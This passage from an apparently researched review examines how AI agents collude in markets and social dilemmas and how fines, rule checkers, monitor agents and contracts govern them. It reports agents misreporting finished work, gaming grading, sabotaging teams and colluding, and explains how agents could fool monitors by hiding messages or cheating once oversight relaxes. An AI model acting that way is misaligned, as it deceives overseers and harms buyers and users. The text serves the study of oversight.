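The 80/5 split that prompted the replication is classed as severe collusion, yet buyers pay less and the firms earn slightly less than they would under competition. The firms have specialised, but they produce so much that prices fall. A perfect division is also classed as severe collusion, and it does hurt buyers.

Specialisation can also save resources. Under competition, for each product, the more expensive producer makes 26.7 units, which wastes $533 a round compared with having the cheaper firm make them. An institution that fines specialisation discourages this saving as well as the collusion.

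Cost differences do not fully explain why agents divide the market, however. GPT-4.1 agents still did so when Lin and colleagues set costs at $49 and $50, which would leave competing firms with nearly equal outputs. That revision of their study also measured consumer surplus separately from concentration. In one GPT-4.1 run with costs of $40 and $50, each firm had a complete monopoly and consumer surplus was about 73% of its competitive level. Across six models, however, many divided the market but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers.

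Output below the competitive level would be a more direct sign of harm. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) used this measure in a market of five GPT-4 firms. In all three experiments, the four largest firms, which together held 95% of the market, consistently produced less than the predicted equilibrium output.

Profits are not conclusive for the two-firm experiment either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report a "profit excess" of 26.63 without a rule. This is the profit of a whole run divided by the competitive profit of a single round, about $2,889 for both firms, minus 1. Total profit therefore equaled 27.6 rounds of competitive profit. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the study the experiment replicates, the firms earned about 45% less than they would have under competition. The lower profits under the institution may reflect fines as well as changes in output.

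A further difficulty with calling the pattern collusion is that market shares do not show whether anyone would punish cheating, and a cartel lasts because its members expect that punishment. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test this directly by copying a running market, forcing one firm in the copy to cheat for one round, and comparing its rival's response with what happens in the original.

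Of the nine prompted models that set prices in Tran and Yu's tests, only GPT-5.2 punished cheating. Many of the others kept prices high out of fixed habit, regardless of what the rival did. Tran and Yu also trained two copies of a small model in the same way, one against a rival that copied its last price and the other against a rival that cheated by undercutting it. The two agents earned the same cartel profits when each played a copy of itself, but only the one trained against the cheating rival responded to price cuts. These results come from pricing and trading games and may not carry over to Cournot markets, but the same test would work there. A researcher could force one firm to sell 20 units of its rival's product and see whether the rival retaliates. If it doesn't, there may be no cartel for fines to break, and correcting the agents' misreading of the market might work better.

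A two-firm market also favours collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that LLM sellers raised prices by 22% in pairs and 36% in groups of three, but by only 11% in groups of four and 3% in groups of five. An institution may therefore have much less collusion to suppress in a larger market.

### Was it the fines?

The institution imposed penalties and also told firms every round whether they were under suspicion and what to do about it, whereas the written ban was a fixed text with no feedback. The researchers also chose the institution's settings through pilot runs, screening out versions that failed to reduce severe market division. The final comparison used fresh runs, but it measured the same outcome that the researchers had used to select those settings.

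A version that sent the same notices without collecting fines would help separate these influences. An experiment on a different kind of collusion suggests that the notices could matter a lot. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's code. The rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the work's complete record, but the channel between them was too narrow to carry that record. The honest verdict was therefore always to reject, while the reward usually favoured accepting. Cahyono waited until a pair had begun to accept each other's unverified work, then continued copies of the same conversation under different conditions.

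A penalty of 10 points for each unverified acceptance had no significant effect without an explanation. GPT-6-Luna pairs colluded in 66% of episodes with the penalty and 83% without it. When an audit message also named the violation, they colluded in 19%. The message had much less effect on the other two models, with collusion at 82% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 86% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

Widening the channel to fit complete records worked for all three, and the agents then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. This remedy has no exact counterpart in the Cournot market, where the temptation comes from the demand for the products rather than from a rule that the agents cannot follow.

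Oversight can also help without graduated fines. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, reports that regulatory oversight reduced collusion among LLM sellers in a simulated auction. The poor result for the written ban, which comes from one text in one market, therefore does not show that instructions never work.

### Checking an act before it takes effect

The Controller lets a firm divide the market and fines it afterwards. Other rule checkers stop an act before it happens, applying the older idea of regimentation to LLM agents.

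*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and an intervention. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The user means their son, but the agent might pick a new colleague with the same name. Any bank transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, makes the agent ask the user first. A rule can also stop the action, run a different one, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

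In tests, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and every hazardous action in a set of simulated household tasks, with delays measured in milliseconds. These results used rules written for the known dangers, and even a consistent checker misses dangers that its rules don't correctly cover. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the household rules, about 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards.

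A rule about a single transfer is easy to check in this way, but market division is harder because it is a pattern over many rounds and two firms. *VIGIL* (2026), which compares several checkers, could only approximate rules about past events in AgentSpec, because AgentSpec's interface covers the pending action. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a checker judge each step in light of everything the agent has done so far. It also argues that the checker must give the same answer to the same input, so that auditors can reproduce its decisions.

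A crude block would be easy to build for the Cournot market. The program could reject any production plan with more than 64% of output in one product. That would eliminate severe collusion as defined on the tier scale, but the firms could still restrict output and raise prices, which the rule doesn't cover.

Evidence is mixed on whether blocking forbidden actions improves an agent's work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that checks before each action can raise the share of tasks completed, because some forbidden actions silently corrupt records and make the task impossible to finish. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured similar checks and found no significant effect.

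### A settlement that refuses impossible acts

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested blocking in a simulated mining settlement whose inhabitants draw water, mine ore and haul it. A central ledger checks every attempted act against the true state of the world, then either adds it to the official history or rejects it and gives a reason.

In one experiment, the researchers told the inhabitants, which were conventional programs rather than LLM agents, about a batch of ore that did not exist. In runs where the inhabitants trusted the source, or where the message bypassed the trust check, they kept trying to act on the false information, and the ledger rejected all 5,455 attempts. In runs where they distrusted the source, they made no such attempts.

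The block kept the falsehood out of the official record, but agents that believed it still planned around it, and each run with believers wasted about 900 acts. These programs couldn't learn from a refusal, so nothing stopped them from trying again. LLM agents did much better with another kind of refusal, which occurred when two inhabitants wanted the same resource. Agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash were refused only one to three times per run, while the conventional programs were refused 39 to 42 times.

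One could object that the ledger refused invalid acts because its designers built it to. Marsden and colleagues reply that engineers also design databases to keep records consistent, and still need to test whether they do so under load. That reply is fair for the thousands of false-premise attempts but weaker for false claims of finished work. The LLM agents made 2,581 claims of finished work and all were true, so the ledger never had to reject one. No agent was rewarded for finding a way around the ledger, and a capable agent with that incentive would be a harder test.

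The same settlement also shows that an automatic judge can be consistently wrong. In a separate set of runs, saboteurs cut mine supports at night, and a fixed series of tests later assigned blame for the collapse. At first, the tests blamed an innocent party in 44 of 107 sabotage cases. The researchers then added one rule that recorded what each warning sign had replaced, so the judge could detect a sudden change. Wrongful verdicts fell to 4, and correct ones rose from 35 to 75.

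### What enforcement costs everyone else

Fines, audits and suspensions can also reduce the value that agents create by trading. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) simulated this effect with mostly scripted agents. It measured toxicity (the average probability that an accepted interaction was harmful) and welfare (the agents' combined payoff).

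The headline result, that strict governance lowered welfare by 40.2% (from 181.38 to 108.50) while toxicity stayed at 0.300, compares two scenarios with different agents. The ungoverned scenario had three honest agents, one opportunist and one deceiver. The strict one added another opportunist and an openly hostile agent, and its harmful interactions did more damage, so keeping toxicity at the same level might even count as a success.

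Tests that changed one measure at a time give a cleaner picture:

| Measure | Setting | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on each interaction | 0% | 0.294 | 136.2 |
| | 30% | 0.313 | 72.4 |
| Chance of an audit | 0% | 0.299 | 111.9 |
| | 50% | 0.300 | 106.7 |
| Toxicity at which an agent is suspended | 0.20 | 0.335 | 38.2 |
| | 0.35 | 0.300 | 108.5 |
| | 0.80 | 0.327 | 147.0 |
| Share of harm charged to each party | 0 | 0.315 | 262.1 |
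| | 1 | 0.315 | −67.5 |

Only suspension reduced toxicity noticeably, and only at a moderate threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 reduced welfare by about a quarter. An even stricter threshold made both toxicity and welfare worse.

Welfare collapses in the last two rows largely because of how the harm is counted. When the share is 0, the welfare figure leaves out the harm that interactions do to others. When the share is 1, each party is charged for the full harm, so it is subtracted twice. The two charges total about 330, so the harm is about 165. Subtracting it once from 262 leaves about 97 at every setting, because the interactions never change. Fines in the Cournot market raise a similar issue, since a fine is not a loss to society if someone else receives the money.

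The scripted agents also could not respond to a penalty by behaving better, so an audit or a tax was only an expense to them. The simulation therefore measured the expense of deterrence but not its possible benefit. In a companion experiment, Aiersilan and Savitt used an adaptive threshold for accepting interactions and charged each party for the full harm. Toxicity fell by 34%, and welfare was 137% higher than with a fixed threshold.

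## Monitor agents that read other agents' conversations

The Oracle in the two-firm market used only output figures and market shares, so it would have missed a chat message in which one firm offered to leave product A to the other. A monitor agent could catch that message because it is a language model that reads what other agents write, usually while they are still working. It can also apply a rule written in English, but its operator pays for everything it reads, and its verdicts are less predictable than a program's.

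### Choosing what to read

*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to spread a limited number of checks over a team whose members build on one another's work. The operator decides what share of the team's outputs to audit each round, and a scheduling program chooses which ones. An auditor model reads each chosen output along with everything that fed into it since the last audited point. If the work looks safe, later agents can rely on it for the rest of the round. If it doesn't, the system stops it from spreading, undoes the affected work, has the agents redo it and audits it again.

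The scheduler weights each output by multiplying the number of rounds since its agent's last audit by the number of outputs an error there could affect, including itself. Suppose a researcher's notes go to an analyst, the analyst's figures to a writer, and the writer's draft to an editor. If an auditor checked all four agents in the last round, their outputs have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. An agent's exposure is the weight of its own output plus the weights of the unaudited work before it, so the exposures are 4, 7, 9 and 10, or 30 in total.

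If the scheduler can audit only one agent, it picks the analyst, because this reduces the inherited exposure of the writer and the editor by 7 units each, or 14 in total. The reduction would be 12 for auditing the researcher, 9 for the writer and 0 for the editor. But if the writer's last audit was five rounds ago, the writer's weight rises from 2 to 10. Auditing the writer then gives a reduction of 17, so the scheduler picks the writer first. It repeats this calculation until it has used up the audit budget. In the final round, it always audits the agent that produces the final result.

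### Saboteurs in the team

To test the scheduler, Wang and colleagues told 20% of the agents to make the team fail by adding false claims, misleading evidence or corrupted intermediate results. One set of tests used five coordination puzzles, such as electing a leader, in networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents.

BRA-Audit has been compared with five other defences. In PeerGuard, agents inspect one another every round. AuditAgent audits round by round, TrinityGuard assigns monitors in advance, and GuardAgent turns safety requirements into executable checks. In Multi-Agent Debate, agents discuss their answers repeatedly.

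| Condition | Average score | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| No saboteurs, no defence | 0.816 | 26.7 |
| Saboteurs, no defence | 0.441 | 39.5 |
| GuardAgent | 0.574 | 42.8 |
| AuditAgent | 0.714 | 48.4 |
| TrinityGuard | 0.763 | 55.0 |
| BRA-Audit | 0.821 | 54.5 |
| PeerGuard | 0.836 | 65.8 |
| Multi-Agent Debate | 0.866 | 76.1 |

BRA-Audit restored the team's normal score with 17% fewer tokens than PeerGuard, but used about twice as many as an undefended team without saboteurs. Teams using PeerGuard or debate scored higher than that undefended team, so these methods must also have corrected ordinary mistakes. The recovered points therefore don't measure how many saboteurs each method caught.

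The results also give only indirect evidence of how early the auditors caught errors. On a set of reasoning problems, auditing every output instead of 20% of them reduced the tokens used to redo work from 2,840 to 940 per problem, presumably because fewer agents had built on each error by the time an auditor found it. The tokens used for the audits themselves rose from 740 to 5,570.

The scheduler did only slightly better than choosing outputs to audit at random. With 40% of outputs audited on the same problems, random selection scored 0.820 and the scheduler 0.860, compared with 0.393 when saboteurs faced no defence. Random selection thus achieved about nine tenths of the scheduler's improvement over no defence, and about 85% of it on an open-ended research task. A platform that doesn't know which agents depend on which can get most of the benefit by choosing at random, which also makes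 its checks harder to predict. Evidence from other systems is scarce. *AgentSoV* (2026), which also selects where to place monitors, found no dedicated benchmark for the problem.

Watching agents less once they have a good record also saves money. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a simulated overseer has a trust score t and watches each episode with probability 1 − t. Trust starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 after each clean episode the overseer watches, up to 0.95. It drops to zero when the overseer intervenes.

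After an agent has had five clean episodes under observation, this overseer watches only one in 20 of its episodes. An agent that waits until then to cheat has at most a 5% chance of being detected, so the deterrence condition requires a sanction of at least 20 times the gain. BRA-Audit is less vulnerable to this tactic because an agent's audit priority rises the longer it goes without an audit.

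### Drones that reset a faulty neighbour

A monitor can also correct the agent it watches. *Enforcement Agents* (Tamang and Bora, 2025) simulates six drones guarding a central zone against intruders for 1,200 steps, or about two minutes. One drone is malicious and ignores intruders. When a monitor sees a drone fail to react to a nearby intruder, it resets that drone to normal behaviour.

Tamang and Bora report success rates of 0% without a monitor, 7.4% with one and 26.7% with two. Their log of individual runs matches the first and last figures (0 and 8 successes in 30 runs each), but it shows only one success in 30 runs (3.3%) with a single monitor. Chance could easily explain the difference between zero successes and one, but it is unlikely to explain the increase from one to eight.

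Finding the malicious drone was often not enough to keep intruders out of the centre. With two monitors, the log records a reset in 19 runs, but intruders still reached the centre in 11 of them. Some resets may have come too late, or five or six loyal drones may be too few to hold the zone. Tamang and Bora had no runs without a malicious drone, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

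The monitors applied a hand-coded rule about distance and did not read any conversation, so the study provides little evidence about whether a language model can recognise misconduct in text. The problem of coverage may also apply to monitors that read conversations, since a monitor with a limited view can't correct what it doesn't see. A more capable agent might also try to look busy when a monitor is near, which the malicious drone did not do.

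### When to step in

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested the timing of interventions with current language models. Small models did back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds and correcting stock. Before each irreversible action, a supervisor model read the run so far and could replace the action, but it could make only one replacement per run. Canale and Soulis then let the worker continue from that point and compared the outcome with replays of the worker's original action.

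Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure because of honest mistakes. Each of the five supervisors intervened in 59 to 62 of those, and in only 1 to 8 of the 25 good runs. But the interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by 31 to 46 percentage points. A supervisor could intervene in a failing run at the wrong moment or with the wrong correction.

GPT-6.1 Sol stepped in earliest, on average about a third of the way through a run, and helped least. In 81% of its interventions in failing runs, it had the worker read something, such as a document or an order, so the worker could still make the same mistake later. When it saw the whole run afterwards and knew the run had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45 points, compared with 31 when it monitored live. Operators should therefore not choose a live monitor by how well it explains past failures.

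Collusion poses the opposite danger, since a monitor may recognise it too late. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tested a trivial rule that looks for a vote for the colluders' option. The rule scored 0.990, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it detected nothing before the vote. The paper therefore recommends scoring monitors on what they detect before the vote and including failed attempts at collusion in the tests.

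Agents can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so a monitor that reads only conversations can in principle always be fooled. *Colosseum* (2026) calls for auditors to analyse messages and actions together. In the camera market, a monitor could compare what a seller promised in each chat with what it shipped. Another option is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* describes a test in which researchers trained a collusive goal into a model's weights. The probes still identified the colluding agents, even from messages the agents wrote before saying anything suspicious in public. But a platform that hosts other people's agents usually can't access their activations.

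### Fifty-eight alarms, nine of them right

When misconduct is rare, even an accurate monitor raises more false alarms than correct ones, as with the wrongful fines in the camera market. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents misbehave, and a monitor has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. On average, it flags 9 of the 10 bad agents and 49.5 of the 990 innocent ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

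Benchmarks can understate the share of a monitor's interventions that are false alarms, because they contain so much misconduct or failure. In Canale and Soulis's test, 62 of the 87 runs (71%) were failing. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 and in 3 of the 25 good runs, so 95% of its interventions were in failing runs. If only 1% of runs were failing and it intervened in the same proportion of failing and good runs, only about 8% of its interventions would be in failing runs.

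A 90% true positive rate is also optimistic for many models. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 answers, half of which contained misbehaviour. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and the models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation was −0.54). When the monitors had to quote evidence for their accusations, they caught more safety violations but also raised many more false alarms.

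A small Qwen model trained on examples of insecure code missed none of the insecure code in the test and raised few false alarms. But it missed 86% of the coding answers that gamed their task, for instance by exploiting a loophole in the grading. Specialised training may therefore make a monitor worse at spotting other kinds of offence, even if it passes a test on the kind it was trained to catch.

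More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. In runs without saboteurs, BRA-Audit raised no false alarms when it audited 20% of outputs. At 40%, it raised a false alarm in about 5% of runs on reasoning problems and 6% on research tasks. When it audited everything, those rates rose to 12% and 16%.

### What a second monitor changes

An operator can pass every alarm to a second monitor and act only if both agree. If the second monitor has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, it confirms 90% of the 9 correct alarms and 5% of the 49.5 false ones, leaving 8.1 correct alarms and 2.5 false ones. This means 77% of the remaining alarms are correct.

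But two language models often make the same mistakes. They may have learned from much the same text, and models from one family also share a design and a developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 33%.

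Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, so did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same error. As a result, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company or family.

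The effect on a second check follows from a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two monitors err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both err is

**p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. These figures come from probes that judged factual claims, so they only illustrate what might happen with monitors that read chats. The table applies them to the 1,000 agents, using the same correlation for false alarms and missed offenders.

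| Rule for acting | Bad agents flagged | Innocent agents flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9.0 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Both monitors agree, independent errors | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Both agree, different families (ρ = 0.26) | 8.3 | 14.7 | 36% |
| Both agree, same family (ρ = 0.36) | 8.4 | 19.4 | 30% |
| Either monitor is enough, independent errors | 9.9 | 96.5 | 9% |

A second monitor still helps when the two monitors' errors are correlated, but far less than if they were independent. Choosing it from another model family raises the share of flags that are correct only from 30% to 36%. A more accurate second monitor would help more, even from the same family. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would raise the share to about half.

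Gorbett and colleagues' own results also show little difference between same-family and mixed pairs of models. With one kind of probe, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they didn't. With another kind, the rates were 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs.

Larger panels have the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine model judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

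An operator can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. When the models answered in text, this test exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both accepted. It can't detect an error when both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because those answers don't contradict each other.

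The second check may work better if it isn't another language model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that reported a task as finished when it wasn't, and found that model judges were poor at spotting these false claims. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies caught four to eight times as many as the best judge for the same amount of human review. The paper recommends using such classifiers to choose which cases to examine, and comparing the agent's claims directly with the state of the system when more is at stake. For the camera seller, that could simply mean checking whether the parcel left.

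### Microsoft's Guardian Agents

Software companies now sell or plan monitor agents for businesses that run many agents of their own. On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced new controls in the business subscription Microsoft 365 E7 and the security platform Project Perception. Microsoft's own post, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), presents the controls as a way to contain the risk from agents and adapt protection continuously. *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Microsoft calls the threat "agentic insiders" because these agents already have access to a company's data and tools.

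The announced functions cover monitoring, adjudication and enforcement. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*, reports that they include assessing each agent's risk, blocking it from making changes, requiring a human to step in and shutting the agent down. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Extends Security Oversight to Workplace AI Agents* (2026), Guardian Agents would supervise activity, while access controls could restrict what agents do.

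In October, Microsoft was still building Guardian Agents, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Builds Controls For 'Insider' Agents To Reduce Risks* (2026). The wider platform became generally available in November with four defensive "blue team" agents and a Recon Agent (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*), but that does not by itself mean that Guardian Agents have shipped.

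These descriptions cover functions, not measured performance. To predict how many alarms will be correct, a customer would need the true and false positive rates on its own agents and an estimate of how many misbehave. The response to an alarm matters just as much. With the error rates in the example above, a monitor that automatically shut down every agent it flagged would stop about 50 innocent agents along with 9 misbehaving ones. If it asked a human first, staff would have to review all of these cases.

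## Social dilemmas with a mediator or a binding contract

Mediators and binding contracts are meant to make misconduct unprofitable, so that even an agent that cares only about its own payoff will cooperate. Monitor agents, by contrast, have to catch misconduct. Game theorists studied mediators and contracts long before LLM agents existed. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared them with two other remedies, repeated play and reputation, on six language models.

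### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs in CoopEval, with player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns one more point in both cases, so it is a dominant action. The same holds for player 2, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Players in the public goods game have a similar incentive to free ride.

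Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

### A mediator that plays for both

A mediator here acts on behalf of the players who delegate to it, much as a navigation app coordinates the routes of the drivers who follow it.

Suppose the mediator's plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Players can still cooperate or defect on their own. Player 1's payoffs are now:

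| Player 1's choice | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If player 2 delegates, player 1 does best by delegating too. The game is symmetric, so it is an equilibrium for both to delegate, and each then gets 2. Delegating is also at least as good for player 1 as any alternative, whatever player 2 does.

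The plan works because the mediator defects when only one player delegates to it. If it cooperated for anyone who delegated, delegating would be no safer than cooperating without the mediator, because player 2 could defect without delegating and get 3, leaving player 1 with nothing.

The mediator makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 whether it defects or delegates, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

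### A contract that charges defectors

Now suppose the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects gives the other player 2 points. If both defect, the transfers cancel out.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Player 1 defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does, so cooperation is the dominant strategy and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

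This is another case of the deterrence condition. The gain from defecting is 1, and the sanction of 2 is certain. If the payment were collected only with probability p, the expected sanction would be 2p, and cooperation would be the better choice only if p were above one half.

The contract takes effect only if both players sign. If either refuses, they play the original game, where each can expect a payoff of 1, so signing is worthwhile. Joint acceptance matters because, as Tewolde and colleagues note, earlier theory showed that side payments do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each player commits to them unilaterally.

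Cooperation between the players can also harm everyone else. In the two-firm market, firms that had divided the products between them could each gain at most $200 a round by entering the other's market. A contract that charged a firm more than $200 for doing so would sustain the cartel and harm buyers.

### Theorem 1

Both examples are cases of Theorem 1 in CoopEval, which applies to any game in which the players choose once and simultaneously. If some combination of actions would give every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the game does, the players can reach those higher payoffs in an equilibrium of the same game with a mediator or a contract. The same is true of repeated play and of a reputation system with complete histories, provided that another round is likely enough.

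The equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning no player would gain by changing plans at any point, even in situations that never arise if everyone follows the plan.

In the proof, players follow the better plan and return to the old equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains one point now and loses one in every later round. CoopEval set the chance of another round at 0.8, so a defector could expect four more rounds and would lose 4 points on average to gain 1. Players saw only the last three rounds, but a defector punished for only three rounds would still lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points on average.

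The theorem does not exclude bad equilibria, such as one in which everybody rejects every contract and defects. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proves a stronger result for contracts. If the game is fully observed and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal. Tewolde and colleagues point out that such contracts can divide the gains very unequally.

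### Six models in four games

CoopEval also used a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who multiplies it by four and decides whether to share the proceeds.

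The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points. Every possible combination of models played three times under every mechanism except reputation.

Each agent proposed its own mediator or contract, then all agents voted for as many of the proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. The agents then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract.

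The table gives average payoffs. The brackets contain the payoffs when everyone defects and when everyone cooperates, which correspond to 0 and 1 on the overall score.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma (1–2) | Public goods (1–1.5) | Traveler's dilemma (2–5) | Trust game (4–10) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.02 | 2.19 | 4.56 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 1.17 | 3.08 | 9.31 | 0.59 |
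| Reputation, partner's record only | 1.41 | 1.09 | 2.12 | 8.00 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 1.36 | 1.05 | 2.07 | 6.55 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 1.83 | 1.24 | 4.00 | 8.83 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 1.84 | 1.44 | 4.13 | 8.67 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and less in the public goods game. Li and Shirado had found that reasoning made models less cooperative, but here the Gemini and Qwen models without reasoning defected too. The models were told to maximise their own points, which may have contributed to the defection.

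Contracts and mediation worked best overall, but repetition did about as well as either in the prisoner's dilemma and better than both in the trust game. Contracts and mediation differed most in the public goods game, where contracts achieved 88% of the possible gain and mediation achieved 47%.

According to Tewolde and colleagues, contracts worked better than mediators because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a good mediator. Agents were more willing to sign the winning contract, and choosing an action after signing was simple.

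The vote also protected the agents from bad proposals, since they needed only one mediator and a single good proposal was often enough. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games.

A contract can still leave some players worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen's average payoff was 1.78, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated fully. Claude's was 0.85, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed, although this figure is very uncertain. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

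### When partners change

In the reputation tests, agents met a random partner each round and could see that partner's recent history. The overall score was 0.32, compared with 0.59 when partners stayed the same. It fell to 0.23 when the history also covered what earlier partners had done.

In theory, the longer records should help, because they can distinguish an agent that punished a defector from one that exploited a cooperator. The models may have struggled to use so much nested information. In the prisoner's dilemma with the longer records, shortening the history from three rounds to two raised the average payoff from 1.36 to 1.54, but lengthening it to four rounds did not lower the payoff.

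The agents also gave one another little reason to build a good reputation, because they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Hu and colleagues argued that reputation fails when an agent can change its model or its name. CoopEval's agents could do neither, and reputation still worked poorly. Mediators and contracts avoid this problem because they can support cooperation in a single encounter between strangers.

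### Selection among models

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. All six models started with equal shares of the population. In each of 1,000 steps, a model's share grew if it earned more than average and shrank if it earned less.

Without a mechanism, selection reduced the score from 0.07 to 0.02 because it eliminated the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the score rose to between 0.99 and 1.00. The method did not suit the reputation tests.

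Selection changed the mix of models but not each model's behavior. Under mediation, for example, GPT-4o scored only 0.24 and lost its share to models that delegated more reliably. The calculation therefore shows that cooperative models did well against the others in this group. The researchers leave testing agents trained to exploit the mechanism for future work.

### What the games take for granted

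CoopEval's program does the monitoring, adjudication and enforcement perfectly and at no cost. A contract for the camera sale would need somebody to do each job:

| Job | In CoopEval | In the camera market |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The program records every action | Someone has to find out whether the seller shipped the camera |
| Adjudication | Each action is one of two to four labelled options | Someone has to decide whether the camera matched its description |
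| Enforcement | The program adds and subtracts points | Someone has to collect the money, for example from a deposit |

The mediator also has to keep to its plan. Suppose both players delegate, but player 2 has bribed the mediator so that, with probability q, it cooperates for player 1 and defects for player 2. Player 1 gets 2(1 − q) on average by delegating, but is guaranteed at least 1 by defecting without the mediator. Delegating is worthwhile only if q is below one half. In CoopEval, q is zero because the program carries out the plan, so the results don't show whether agents would trust an outside company or another LLM with their choices.

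Some theoretical models assume even more. In *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015), a "strong" mediator receives the true private information of every player who opts in. On a real platform, someone would have to verify that information.

A different kind of contract can reduce the need for monitoring. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) uses agreements that only transfer rewards, because these can be easier to specify or enforce than required actions. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma gives half of their earnings to the other, cooperating brings 2 rather than 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 rather than 1 against a defector, so cooperation is dominant again. The same holds for any share above one third and up to one half. Nobody has to know who defected, but someone still has to verify earnings and collect the transfers.

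### Contracts that nobody enforces

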